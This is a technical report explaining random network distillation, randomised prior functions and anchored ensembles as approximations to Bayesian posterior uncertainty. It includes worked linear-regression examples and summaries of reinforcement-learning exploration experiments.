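# Randomised priors and the Bayesian reading of random network distillation

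## Uncertainty about a model's weights and how it is measured

Random network distillation (RND) estimates how unfamiliar an input is to a neural network. It uses two networks of the same design, a target and a predictor. The target keeps its initial random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes, while the predictor is trained to copy the target's outputs on a set of training inputs. The distillation error at a new input is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. This error tends to be small near the training inputs and larger away from them. Researchers have used it to steer exploration in reinforcement learning and to flag inputs unlike the training data.

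*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it had remained unclear whether the distillation error relates to either the disagreement within an ensemble of networks or the uncertainty that Bayesian inference produces. A high error might mean only that the input is unusual, which is already useful to know. The Bayesian reading is stronger. Many settings of a model's weights fit the same training data, and their predictions nearly agree at familiar inputs but scatter at unfamiliar ones. On this reading, the distillation error measures the scatter. Whether a high error reflects uncertainty about which weights are right depends on how that uncertainty is defined, and in linear regression it has an exact definition.

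### From weights to predictions

Take a model whose prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features of the input, $f(x) = \phi(x)^\top w$, and suppose that each label is $f(x)$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, give the Bayesian treatment in the chapter *Regression*. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights that expresses belief before any data arrive, here a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_p$. The likelihood is the probability density of the observed labels for a given setting of the weights, and it is highest for weights whose predictions pass close to those labels. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it integrates to one:

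$$p(w \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(\text{data} \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'}.$$

The result is the posterior, the distribution over weights that takes the data into account. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise it is Gaussian as well, and its covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w \mid \text{data}) = \Big( \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top + \Sigma_p^{-1} \Big)^{-1}.$$

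Every training input $x_i$ adds one term to the sum, and that term tightens the posterior along a single direction in weight space, the direction of $\phi(x_i)$. Because the prediction is linear in the weights, the spread over weights turns into a spread over predictions in one line:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid \text{data}) = \phi(x)^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(w \mid \text{data})\, \phi(x).$$

This is the posterior variance at $x$, the quantity against which the rest of the argument compares the distillation error.

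For example, let $\phi(x) = (1, x)$, so that the model is a straight line with an intercept and a slope, and set the prior covariance to the identity and the noise variance to 1. Before any data, the variance of the prediction is $1 + x^2$, which is 2 at both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. Suppose two labels are then observed, both at $x = 1$. The posterior variance becomes $(3 - 4x + 3x^2)/5$, which is 0.4 at $x = 1$ but still 2 at $x = -1$. The observations give information about the sum of intercept and slope, which is the height of the line at $x = 1$, but none about the intercept minus the slope, which is the height at $x = -1$. Neither weight is well determined on its own, since each has variance 0.6. The prediction at an input is uncertain to the extent that it depends on the combination of weights that the data do not determine.

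### The same calculation over functions

We can restate all of this without mentioning weights. The kernel $k(x, x') = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma_p\, \phi(x')$ is the prior covariance between the predictions at inputs $x$ and $x'$. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a kernel specify it completely. The Bayesian linear model is one example of a Gaussian process.

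Write $K$ for the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, $k_*$ for the vector of kernel values between the test input $x$ and each training input, and $y$ for the vector of labels. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior at $x$ is Gaussian with

$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

$$\text{variance} = k(x, x) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

The variance is the prior variance minus the part that the training inputs explain. Rasmussen and Williams show that these formulas agree exactly with the ones over weights. In the straight-line case the kernel is $1 + xx'$, which is zero for the pair $x = 1$ and $x' = -1$, so training at $x = 1$ leaves the variance at $x = -1$ unchanged at 2. If the kernel fades with distance, the variance returns to its prior value far from all data. The functional form matters here because a very wide network with random weights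 behaves as a draw from a Gaussian process, so the same two formulas apply to such networks.

The labels $y$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If the two labels at $x = 1$ are both 1, the mean prediction there is 0.8. If they are 100 and −100, it is 0. The posterior variance is 0.4 in both cases, even though labels 200 apart are very implausible when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

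This measure of uncertainty is independent of the labels only if the noise is Gaussian with a known variance and the kernel is fixed in advance. In practice people often tune both the noise variance and the kernel to the labels, which makes the uncertainty depend on the labels indirectly. Rasmussen and Williams give an example with data generated from a kernel of length-scale 1 (roughly the distance over which the function changes appreciably) and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they set the length-scale to 0.3 and fit the remaining settings to the data, the noise estimate falls to 0.00005 and the error bars grow rapidly between data points. With a length-scale of 3, the noise estimate rises to 0.89, and the model treats most of the real signal as noise. In classification, where the noise is not Gaussian, the uncertainty depends on the labels even without tuning.

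Where the conditions hold, a procedure that never sees the task's labels can in principle compute the exact posterior variance, provided it uses the right inputs, kernel and noise level. The predictor in RND trains on the task's inputs, with the outputs of a random network in place of the true labels. Its distillation error could not be connected to the posterior variance if that variance depended on the true labels.

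### Lack of data and noise in the outcomes

Posterior variance covers only part of what makes a prediction uncertain. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the distinction with a coin that has come up heads and tails equally often. As the flips accumulate, belief about the coin's bias concentrates around one half, but each flip still comes out as 0 or 1. Uncertainty about the bias is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data. The uncertainty about the next flip given the bias is called aleatoric, and more flips don't reduce it because it comes from randomness in the outcome.

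A coin of unknown bias shows how predictive variance splits into epistemic and aleatoric parts. If heads counts as 1, tails counts as 0, and every bias is equally likely at first, the variance of the next flip is 1/4, and it stays at 1/4 as long as heads and tails come up equally often. The epistemic share of that variance is a third before any flips, about 8% after five heads and five tails, and about 0.1% after five hundred of each, even though the total is unchanged. In regression, the posterior variance is the epistemic part, and adding the aleatoric part, $\sigma^2$, gives the predictive variance for a noisy label.

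The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone with full knowledge of a coin's physical state could predict the toss better than chance, and the uncertainty would then count as epistemic. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects to the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data would reduce. It describes uncertainty that no amount of data from the distribution in use can remove, although a single sample from elsewhere would. The straight line above behaves this way. A million more labels at $x = 1$ would leave the variance at $x = -1$ at 2, but one label at $x = -1$ would cut it to $2/3$. The usual definition still holds if "more data" includes data from the region in question, and this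 report uses the term in that sense.

### Why networks need a substitute for the posterior

None of the closed formulas apply to an ordinary neural network. Its output is not linear in the weights, so the product of prior and likelihood is not Gaussian, and the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule runs over millions of dimensions and has no closed form. The posterior also has many separate peaks, so methods that fit a single Gaussian around one good solution miss the other peaks.

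The most thorough attempt to sample from such a posterior is *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), which ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer image classifier and a text classifier. The method's samples converge to the true posterior if it runs long enough, but a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, even with the computation spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips.

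They also checked convergence by comparing independent runs with a statistic that is close to 1 when the runs have explored the same distribution. For the predicted probabilities on test inputs, 91% of the values on the image task and 98% on the text task fell below 1.1. For the weights, most values were small but some were very large, so the runs had settled in different regions of weight space while making nearly the same predictions. This is possible because different weights can produce the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function. Much uncertainty about a network's weights therefore has no effect on its predictions, so the distribution over functions is the one worth approximating.

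Sampling has since come to require much less computation. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that once each run has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as ordinary training, and they collect results on networks with up to 73 million parameters trained in full. They also concede that nobody can guarantee convergence at this scale, so the samples remain an approximation. Each stored sample also needs its own pass through the network at prediction time, so a prediction can take up to a thousand times as much computation as one from a single network.

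Most practitioners have used a simpler method, the deep ensemble, which consists of several networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Their disagreement at an input serves as the epistemic uncertainty there. If each network also estimates the noise, the average of those estimates gives the aleatoric part. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that five networks is a common choice, with diminishing returns beyond that, and that ensembles have consistently beaten approximate Bayesian methods in benchmarks, though by less once the individual networks are properly calibrated. The usual explanation is that different starting weights lead training to different peaks of the posterior. An ensemble of five takes five times as much computation as one network, in both training and prediction, and RND would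 avoid this extra computation.

Training an ensemble looks like Bayesian updating, because it pulls all members to the same values at the training inputs, while elsewhere their outputs keep some of their initial variety. But the method doesn't specify a prior or guarantee that the remaining variety has the size Bayes' rule would give it. According to Sommer and Rügamer, an ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictions of ensembles differed from those of their sampled posterior, but were closer to them than the predictions of standard variational inference, which fits one simple distribution to the posterior. Small ensembles also have sampling error. If the outputs are Gaussian, a variance estimated from five members has a standard error of about 70% of the true variance.

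### Calibration and ranking

A model's uncertainty is calibrated, in the strict sense, when its stated size matches the errors that occur. If a regression model gives a mean and a variance at each input, its squared errors should on average equal the stated variances, and its 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time.

Many uses of uncertainty scores don't require the scores to have the right size. Flagging unfamiliar inputs, for example, only requires scores that are higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or squaring them all leaves it unchanged. Even a perfect AUROC is therefore no evidence that the scores have the right size.

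Zanger and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very wide networks, half of RND's distillation error, averaged over several outputs, has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble. Omitting the factor of one half would not change how the inputs are ranked. But if the ensemble variance were correct and the errors Gaussian, 90% intervals built from the doubled variance would contain the true value about 98% of the time. Conversely, a model that reports the same variance for every input, equal to its average squared error, gets the size right on average but cannot distinguish between inputs.

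An exact posterior is guaranteed to be calibrated only if the true function is a draw from the prior and the noise is as the model assumes. Its 90% intervals then contain the truth 90% of the time, on average over such draws. If the prior is badly chosen, even an exact posterior can be too wide or too narrow. Izmailov and colleagues found a related problem with their sampled posteriors, which detected unusual inputs well but generalised surprisingly poorly when the test data came from a shifted distribution.

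One can sometimes repair a wrong scale easily by comparing the stated uncertainties with the actual errors on held-out data and multiplying by a correction factor. This works for inputs that resemble the held-out data, but Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the corrected confidence can still be high for wrong predictions once the inputs shift. RND is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, which held-out data by definition do not cover.

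## 2018: Drawing posterior samples by training against a random prior

Far from all data, the posterior variance stays close to the prior variance, so a method that approximates it there needs some form of prior. The best-known ensemble method for exploration in reinforcement learning had no prior until 2018. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Many agents estimate a value function, which gives the expected total future reward for each action in each state, and take the action with the highest estimate. An agent that does only this may never return to an action it has wrongly undervalued. It also has to explore, and to do that well it needs a measure of how uncertain its estimates are.

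Thompson sampling explores by drawing one value function from the agent's posterior before each episode and acting on it until the episode ends. An action of uncertain value looks good in some draws, so the agent tries it. If the action turns out to be poor, later draws stop favouring it. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) stress that the agent must also be willing to take losses over several steps to reach a state it knows little about, which they call deep exploration. Occasional random actions rarely achieve this because they seldom form the right sequence. Thompson sampling requires draws from a posterior over value functions, but nobody can compute that posterior for a neural network.

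### Ensembles without a prior

By early 2018 researchers had two substitutes. Randomised least-squares value iteration, which dates from work by Wen in 2014, refits the value function before each episode, adding Gaussian noise to the observed rewards and pulling the weights towards a random draw from the prior. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues prove that it explores efficiently when the value function is a table with one entry for each state and action. Bootstrapped DQN, from 2016, works with neural networks (a DQN, or deep Q-network, is an agent whose value function is a neural network). It trains an ensemble in which each member sees a different random resample of the agent's experience, and the agent follows one randomly chosen member per episode. The method has no equivalent of the random draw from the prior.

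The resampling comes from the statistical bootstrap, which refits a model to resampled data to see how much the fit varies. All of that variation comes from the data. Suppose a model with a single weight, which is its prediction for every input, is fitted to nine labels with variance 1. Across resamples, the fitted weight has a variance of about 0.11. If the nine labels are all equal, every resample is the same and the variance is 0.

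If an agent has never seen a nonzero reward, every resample of its experience contains only zero rewards. A DQN's label for an action is the reward plus the network's own highest value estimate for the next state, so a network that outputs zero everywhere produces labels that are all zero and fits them perfectly.

Different starting weights alone may not make the members disagree much at states the agent has not visited. Osband and colleagues give a small regression example with eleven evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, all labelled zero except the last, and networks with two hidden layers of 20 units. An ensemble whose members differed only in their starting weights had almost no spread anywhere, even far from the data. A bootstrapped ensemble had a wide spread to the right of the data, because the resamples differ in how much weight they give the one non-zero label, but almost none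 to the left, where the nearby labels are all zero.

Such an ensemble assigns unvisited states a value of zero with near certainty. If moving carries any penalty, the agent's best plan is to stay where it is. A random prior changes this even when its mean is zero, because the agent takes the best of several actions. If a prior gives two actions independent values with mean 0 and variance 1, the larger of the two is 0.56 on average. Some members therefore assign high values to unvisited states until data correct those estimates.

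### A posterior sample from an optimisation problem

To find a prior that would work with networks, Osband and colleagues began with Bayesian linear regression. Take the model $f(x) = \phi(x)^\top w$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, as before, and a Gaussian prior with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $\lambda I$. Their Lemma 3 replaces the formula for the posterior with a procedure. Add an independent Gaussian draw with variance $\sigma^2$ to each label $y_i$, and call the result $\tilde y_i$. Draw a weight vector $\tilde w$ from the prior. Then find the $w$ that minimises

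$$\sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - \phi(x_i)^\top w\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\, \lVert w - \tilde w \rVert^2 .$$

The minimiser is an exact draw from the posterior, and resampling both the noise and $\tilde w$ gives another, independent draw. This is the penalty form of the lemma. The penalty pulls each solution towards its own random point $\tilde w$, rather than towards zero as ordinary weight decay does.

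The additive form keeps $\tilde w$ frozen and trains a correction to it:

$$\tilde w + \arg\min_w \Big\{ \sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - \phi(x_i)^\top (\tilde w + w)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\, \lVert w \rVert^2 \Big\}.$$

Here $\phi(x)^\top \tilde w$ is the randomised prior function, a random function that training does not change. The trainable part fits the difference between the noisy labels and the prior function, and the penalty keeps the trainable part small.

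The proof needs only the mean and the covariance of the minimiser. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the $\phi(x_i)^\top$, and let $A = \Phi^\top \Phi / \sigma^2 + I/\lambda$, which is the inverse of the posterior covariance. Setting the gradient of the penalty form to zero gives

$$w^* = A^{-1} \Big( \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \Phi^\top \tilde y + \frac{1}{\lambda} \tilde w \Big).$$

This is linear in $\tilde y$ and $\tilde w$, both of which are Gaussian, so $w^*$ is Gaussian too. The noisy labels have mean $y$ and the prior draw has mean $\bar w$. Putting these in gives $A^{-1}(\Phi^\top y/\sigma^2 + \bar w/\lambda)$, the posterior mean. Since the two draws are independent, their contributions to the covariance add up:

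$$\mathrm{Cov}(w^*) = A^{-1} \Big( \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \Phi^\top \Phi + \frac{1}{\lambda} I \Big) A^{-1} = A^{-1} A A^{-1} = A^{-1}.$$

The $\Phi^\top \Phi$ term comes from the label noise and the $I$ term comes from the prior draw, and both are needed to get the posterior covariance. Substituting $u = \tilde w + w$ turns the additive form into the penalty form in $u$, so the two give the same sample.

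### What the prior draw and the label noise each contribute

The single-weight model shows how the two sources divide the variance. Let the prior variance and the noise variance both be 1, and let the input always be 1. After nine observations the posterior variance is $1/(9+1) = 0.1$. The procedure returns

$$w^* = \frac{\tilde y_1 + \dots + \tilde y_9 + \tilde w}{10}.$$

Each of the ten independent draws has variance 1 and weight one tenth, so it contributes 0.01 to the variance. The nine label perturbations contribute 0.09 and the prior draw contributes 0.01, for a total of exactly 0.1. The additive form gives the same answer, because the trained correction is the sum of the nine residuals $\tilde y_i - \tilde w$ divided by 10, and adding $\tilde w$ to it gives the expression above.

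More generally, let $s$ be the posterior variance as a fraction of the prior variance. The prior draw contributes a fraction $s^2$ of the prior variance, and the label noise contributes $s(1-s)$. With several weights, the same split holds along each principal direction of the posterior, once the weights are rescaled so that the prior covariance is the identity. The straight line from the previous section, with two labels at $x = 1$, has $s = 1/5$ in the direction that the data inform and $s = 1$ in the direction that they don't.

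| Case | Posterior variance | From the prior draw | From the label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, nine labels | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Straight line at $x = 1$ | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Straight line at $x = -1$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Where there are many noisy labels, most of the uncertainty comes from the noise and the prior hardly matters, but the prior draw supplies all the uncertainty where the data provide no information. This also explains why the bootstrap could look adequate on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones, since resampling imitates only the label noise.

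### Older versions of the method

Geostatisticians were drawing conditional samples in this way in the 1970s. *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020) traces the additive form to Georges Matheron's work in that field, which Journel and Huijbregts popularised in 1978. Matheron's rule draws a whole function $\tilde f$ from the prior and then corrects it. For a Gaussian process with mean zero, in the notation of the previous section and with $\varepsilon$ for the vector of label perturbations, the corrected function is

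$$\tilde f(x) + k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \big( y + \varepsilon - \tilde f(X) \big),$$

where $\tilde f(X)$ holds the values of the prior draw at the training inputs. The second term is the formula for the posterior mean, applied to what remains of the noisy labels after subtracting the prior draw.

The penalty form has a separate history in the study of groundwater and oil reservoirs, where the problem is to infer the properties of buried rock from a few indirect measurements. *Revising the stochastic iterative ensemble smoother* (2019) dates the method, under the name randomised maximum likelihood, to Kitanidis in 1995 and Oliver in 1996. A 1998 version of the ensemble Kalman filter starts from the same random draws, according to *Hybrid iterative ensemble smoother for history matching of hierarchical models* (2022). *The Ensemble Kalman Update is an Empirical Matheron Update* (2025)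 identifies that filter's update as Matheron's rule with covariances estimated from the ensemble.

The idea also appeared in image processing and machine learning. Papandreou and Yuille, in *Gaussian sampling by local perturbations*, add noise to each Gaussian factor of a model and then solve for the most probable state. Orieux, Féron and Giovannelli (2011), in *Efficient sampling of high-dimensional Gaussian fields*, call this perturbation-optimisation and prove it correct with the same covariance calculation as above. They use it to reconstruct a 256 by 256 image from five blurred images at half the resolution, a problem for which no existing sampler was practical. Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, connect the two traditions by showing that Matheron's rule is the dual of the penalty form,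 meaning it solves the same problem over observations instead of weights.

Osband and colleagues cite none of these works. They cite the 2017 paper on randomised value functions for the proof. That paper derives the penalty form for use in exploration. Their own contribution was to apply the additive form to deep networks and show that it mattered there.

### From linear regression to deep networks

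The algorithm for networks trains $K$ members, each with its own perturbed copy of the data and its own prior function $p_k$ (in the experiments, a network with frozen random weights). The trainable network $f_{\theta_k}$ starts from separate random weights, and gradient descent adjusts it until the sum $f_{\theta_k} + p_k$ fits the perturbed data. This sum is also the member's prediction. A flexible enough network can cancel its prior function at the training inputs, so the members agree there. Training does not require it to do so elsewhere, so the members differ.

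Several parts of the proof fail for neural networks. The penalty and additive forms agree in a linear model because adding two functions is the same as adding their weights. This doesn't hold in a network, so the two forms become different algorithms. The posterior is also no longer Gaussian, so its mean and covariance don't determine it.

Users of the older methods had already encountered the second problem. *Randomized maximum likelihood based posterior sampling* (Ba, de Wiljes and colleagues, 2021) derives the weight that each sample needs when the model is nonlinear. The weight depends on how the optimisation stretches or compresses the space of random draws. A single draw can also have several solutions, and exact sampling has to include all of them, even those that are not minima. Practitioners seldom compute the weights, because the second derivatives they require are infeasible to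 compute in high dimensions. On a test problem whose posterior had two peaks, approximate weights applied to minimisers alone gave good samples from both peaks but too few from the region between them. A neural network's posterior has far more peaks, and the 2018 algorithm uses no weights.

The algorithm departs from the lemma in other ways that would matter even in a linear model. It has no explicit penalty on the trainable network and relies on gradient descent to keep the correction simple. In the single-weight model, dropping the penalty would remove the prior's influence and raise the variance from 0.1 to 0.11. For the straight line at $x = -1$, dropping it would do no harm if training started from zero, because fitting the data never moves the weights in a direction that changes the prediction there. But the trainable network starts from random weights, and what remains of them after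 training adds to the spread. If they had the same distribution as the prior, the variance at $x = -1$ would be 4 instead of 2. Stopping optimisation early also introduces an error, as *High-dimensional Gaussian sampling* (2020) notes even for the exact linear method.

For the label noise, Osband and colleagues returned to the bootstrap and included each experience in a given member's data with probability one half. This avoids specifying a noise variance and lets the perturbation differ from state to state. They claim only that the method passes a "sanity check" in the linear case, unlike several popular alternatives.

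One alternative was to fit a Gaussian to each state's value by variational inference. Suppose one state always leads to another whose value is unknown. The two values should be equally uncertain. But if an algorithm fits the earlier value by squared error to independent draws of the later one, the best fit has the right mean and zero variance, so the uncertainty disappears after one step. The ensemble avoids this because each member computes its labels from its own estimates, including its prior function. If a member's estimate for a distant state is high, training also raises its estimates for all the states on the way there.

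### The chain and cartpole experiments

The main test in 2018 was a family of artificial problems that an agent can solve only by deep exploration. The agent starts at the top left of an $N$ by $N$ grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. It has two actions, and the one that moves it right is chosen at random for each cell and then stays fixed. Each move to the right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, moves to the left carry no penalty, and the only positive reward, of 1, is at the far right. The agent reaches it only by moving right at every step, for a total of 0.99. Every other policy earns zero or less, so the agent learns early on to avoid moving right. An agent that explores by random actions needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to reach the reward.

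Osband and colleagues tested sizes from 5 to 60, using ensembles of 20 small networks, five random seeds and up to 500,000 episodes. They compared three kinds of bootstrapped ensemble: one without a prior, one with a penalty that pulled the weights back towards their random starting values, and one with an additive prior function. An agent counted as successful once its average shortfall from the best possible return dropped below 0.9 per episode. This threshold is lenient, but an agent must still find the reward repeatedly to meet it.

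All three did much better than a standard agent that takes occasional random actions, but only the additive version kept solving the problem as the grid grew. Its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$, which is 216,000 for a grid of size 60, while $2^N$ is about $10^{18}$. Tuning the strength of the weight penalty helped little or not at all. Larger ensembles helped, though the gain levelled off early. Dropout, which randomly switches off units, and NoisyNet, which learns how much noise to add to the weights, both failed on large grids, as did a bonus for rarely visited states.

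Exploration works if, whenever the agent reaches new territory, at least one member's prior makes the next unseen state look worth reaching. When the agent follows that member, it heads for that state, and the result corrects the member's estimate. No single prior function has to encode a good policy, and on a large grid one is extremely unlikely to.

The second test was cartpole swing-up, in which the agent moves a cart to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. The agent earned a reward only while the pole was upright, nearly still and close to the centre, and it lost 0.1 for each move. Only the ensemble with additive priors learned the task. A standard DQN, a bootstrapped ensemble without a prior and D4PG, then a leading algorithm for continuous control, never got a positive return. The authors also reported that the prior made a large difference on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*,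 where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

These results are now mainly of historical interest as a record of what agents could do. They showed that a random prior could change an agent's behaviour. But a good return is not evidence that the ensemble's spread is the right size, because an agent can explore well with uncertainty estimates several times too large, provided they shrink as data arrive.

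The additive and penalty versions are identical in the linear case, so the gap between them here needs an explanation. Osband and colleagues suggest that, because a network has very many weights and few outputs, a penalty on the weights may have little control over the function, while a frozen prior function acts on the outputs directly. They add that starting weights affect how well a network trains and generalises, and that the penalty version uses the same random draw as both starting point and prior. They present this as a hypothesis, and the chain experiment does not isolate it. They tuned the strength of the penalty in the penalty version and the size of the prior function in the additive version, where they chose a size ten times that of an ordinary random network. Part of the additive version's advantage may therefore come from its larger prior.

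### Anchored ensembles

Another group developed the penalty form in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018), which appeared a month before the paper on prior functions. It proposed tying each member's weights to a random anchor and gave a proof that this performs full Bayesian inference if the likelihood is Gaussian in the weights and training finds the optimum. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account, which places the method among older ones from reservoir modelling and works out how the result depends on the choice of anchors.

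Anchored ensembles add no noise to the labels. If the anchors are drawn from the prior, members differ only through those draws, and their covariance is $\Sigma_{\text{post}} \Sigma_p^{-1} \Sigma_{\text{post}}$ instead of the posterior covariance $\Sigma_{\text{post}}$. In the single-weight model, the mean is right but the variance is 0.01, a tenth of the correct value. Correlations between weights are too strong. For the straight line with two labels at $x = 1$, the true correlation between intercept and slope is −0.67, and an anchored ensemble gives −0.92.

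Wider anchors would correct this. Pearce and colleagues show that the method recovers the exact posterior if the anchors have covariance $\Sigma_p + \Sigma_p \Sigma_{\text{like}}^{-1} \Sigma_p$, where $\Sigma_{\text{like}}^{-1}$ measures how sharply the data determine the weights. In the single-weight model, the anchors then need a variance of 10 instead of 1. $\Sigma_{\text{like}}$ is not known in advance for most models, so they draw the anchors from the prior and accept the error. For linear models, Antorán and colleagues move the label noise into the anchor by adding a weighted sum of the noise draws to the draw from the prior, which gives the anchor exactly the required covariance. They did this to reduce gradient variance during training, and they applied the method to a linearised image classifier with 11 million parameters.

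Anchors drawn from the prior give the right answer in two special cases. The first is a weight that doesn't affect the fit to the training data but does affect predictions on other inputs, such as a weight attached to a corner pixel that is blank in every training image. Its posterior is its prior, which the anchor reproduces. The second is a set of perfectly correlated weights, where the data fix one combination almost exactly and leave the rest free. Both cases follow from the split into $s^2$ and $s(1-s)$, because an anchored ensemble replaces $s$ by $s^2$, which changes nothing when $s$ is 0 or 1.

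Pearce and colleagues argue that wide networks come close to these conditions, since many hidden units are inactive over the whole range of the data and others switch on between the same two data points. As evidence, they show small problems on which the anchored ensemble looks much like the exact posterior. They also measured the ensemble's difference from an exact Gaussian process on a dataset of Boston house prices. The difference shrank as they used wider networks and more of them, but some of it remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

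They also compared ensembles on standard regression datasets by negative log likelihood, which penalises wrong predictions and too much or too little uncertainty, so lower is better. Anchored ensembles did best on datasets with little label noise, scoring 0.37 against 1.18 for deep ensembles on the yacht dataset. Deep ensembles did better on the song dataset, which was the noisiest, scoring 3.35 against 3.60, but they had the advantage of a noise estimate that varied with the input.

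The test on unfamiliar images was closer to how RND is used. After training on pictures of clothing, five anchored networks were at least 90% confident on about 4% of handwritten digits, compared with 10% for five networks with no penalty and 7% for five with ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. On types of clothing held out of training, however, the anchored networks were that confident slightly more often than those with weight decay, at 45% against 43%.

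Leaving out the added label noise doesn't matter when the labels are noise-free. In a linear model, noise-free data either determine the weights along a direction exactly or leave the prior variance along it unchanged, so $s$ is always 0 or 1. Fitting each random draw from the prior to the same noise-free labels therefore produces samples from the posterior without perturbing the data.

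## 2018: Random network distillation and its Bayesian reading

Anchored ensembles and ensembles with prior functions both need several trained networks. In October 2018, four months after the paper on prior functions, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured unfamiliarity using one trained network and one frozen one. They designed the method, random network distillation (RND), to make agents explore. Its Bayesian reading comes from three paragraphs in the paper that connect it to prior functions. In a linear model, the argument in those paragraphs is exact up to a factor of two if the labels are noise-free, but it can be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred if they are noisy.

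### The bonus

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. At step $t$ the agent receives $e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ is the reward from the environment and $i_t$ is the bonus. If the environment has few states, the bonus can be $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a state the agent has visited $n$ times. In a video game hardly any screen appears twice, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1.

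Burda and colleagues replaced the count with a prediction error. The target $f$ turns an observation into a vector of $k$ numbers, and the predictor $\hat f$, with weights $\theta$, trains on the observations that the agent collects, to minimise

$$\lVert \hat f(x; \theta) - f(x) \rVert^2 .$$

The bonus for a step is the same expression, evaluated at the resulting observation. The agent collects a batch of experience and computes the bonuses. Then the policy and the predictor both train on that batch, so the bonus shrinks for the kinds of screen the agent sees often.

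The raw bonus varies widely between games and during training. Burda and colleagues therefore divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's accumulated bonuses. This makes the method easier to tune but discards the absolute size of the error, which is needed for a calibrated uncertainty estimate.

### The noisy TV problem

Many earlier bonuses used the error in predicting the next observation from the current observation and the action. Suppose an action tosses a coin and the screen then shows 1 for heads or 0 for tails. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25, however many tosses the agent has seen. An agent rewarded for this error can keep tossing the coin forever. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent keeps watching a television that shows static. OpenAI's *reinforcement learning with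 prediction based rewards*, a companion page to the paper, demonstrates the problem in a maze that contains a TV with random channels.

In RND, the predictor receives a screen that has already appeared and has to reproduce the target's output for it. The heads screen and the tails screen each have their own fixed target vector. After a few tosses, the predictor has learned both vectors, and the agent gets no further bonus for tossing the coin.

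Burda and colleagues tested this difference on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* by changing only the prediction problem. In the alternative version, the predictor had to predict the random features of the next observation before seeing it. The game randomly ignored a quarter of the agent's choices and repeated its previous action instead. Near a doorway, this made it impossible to know which room would appear next, and the agent with the alternative bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, against 8,152 for RND.

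OpenAI called RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem". That is right when a coin flip picks one of two screens, but real static never repeats. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes noisy TVs as a problem for novelty bonuses as well as for prediction errors. In the test environment of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half the cells of a grid each show 200 random binary pixels, redrawn on every visit, so there are about $10^{60}$ possible images. The experiment tests one version of RND that receives the agent's row and column and another that receives the pixels. In the version with coordinates, the bonus for a noisy cell fades as it does for any other cell. The version with pixels gets a new input on every visit to a noisy cell, and its bonus there fades only if the predictor learns to copy the target on static in general. Uncertainty about the target's output for a new image of static is epistemic,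 since more data would reduce it, but it is useless to the agent.

### Four sources of prediction error

Burda and colleagues give four reasons why a prediction error can be high. The predictor may have trained on too few similar examples, which is the epistemic part and the only one they want. The target may be random, which is the aleatoric part. The predictor may lack necessary information or be too simple to represent the answer, which they call model misspecification. The optimiser may fail to find the best available predictor, which they call learning dynamics. RND removes the randomness by using a deterministic target. It also removes misspecification if the predictor can represent the target, for example because both have the same architecture.

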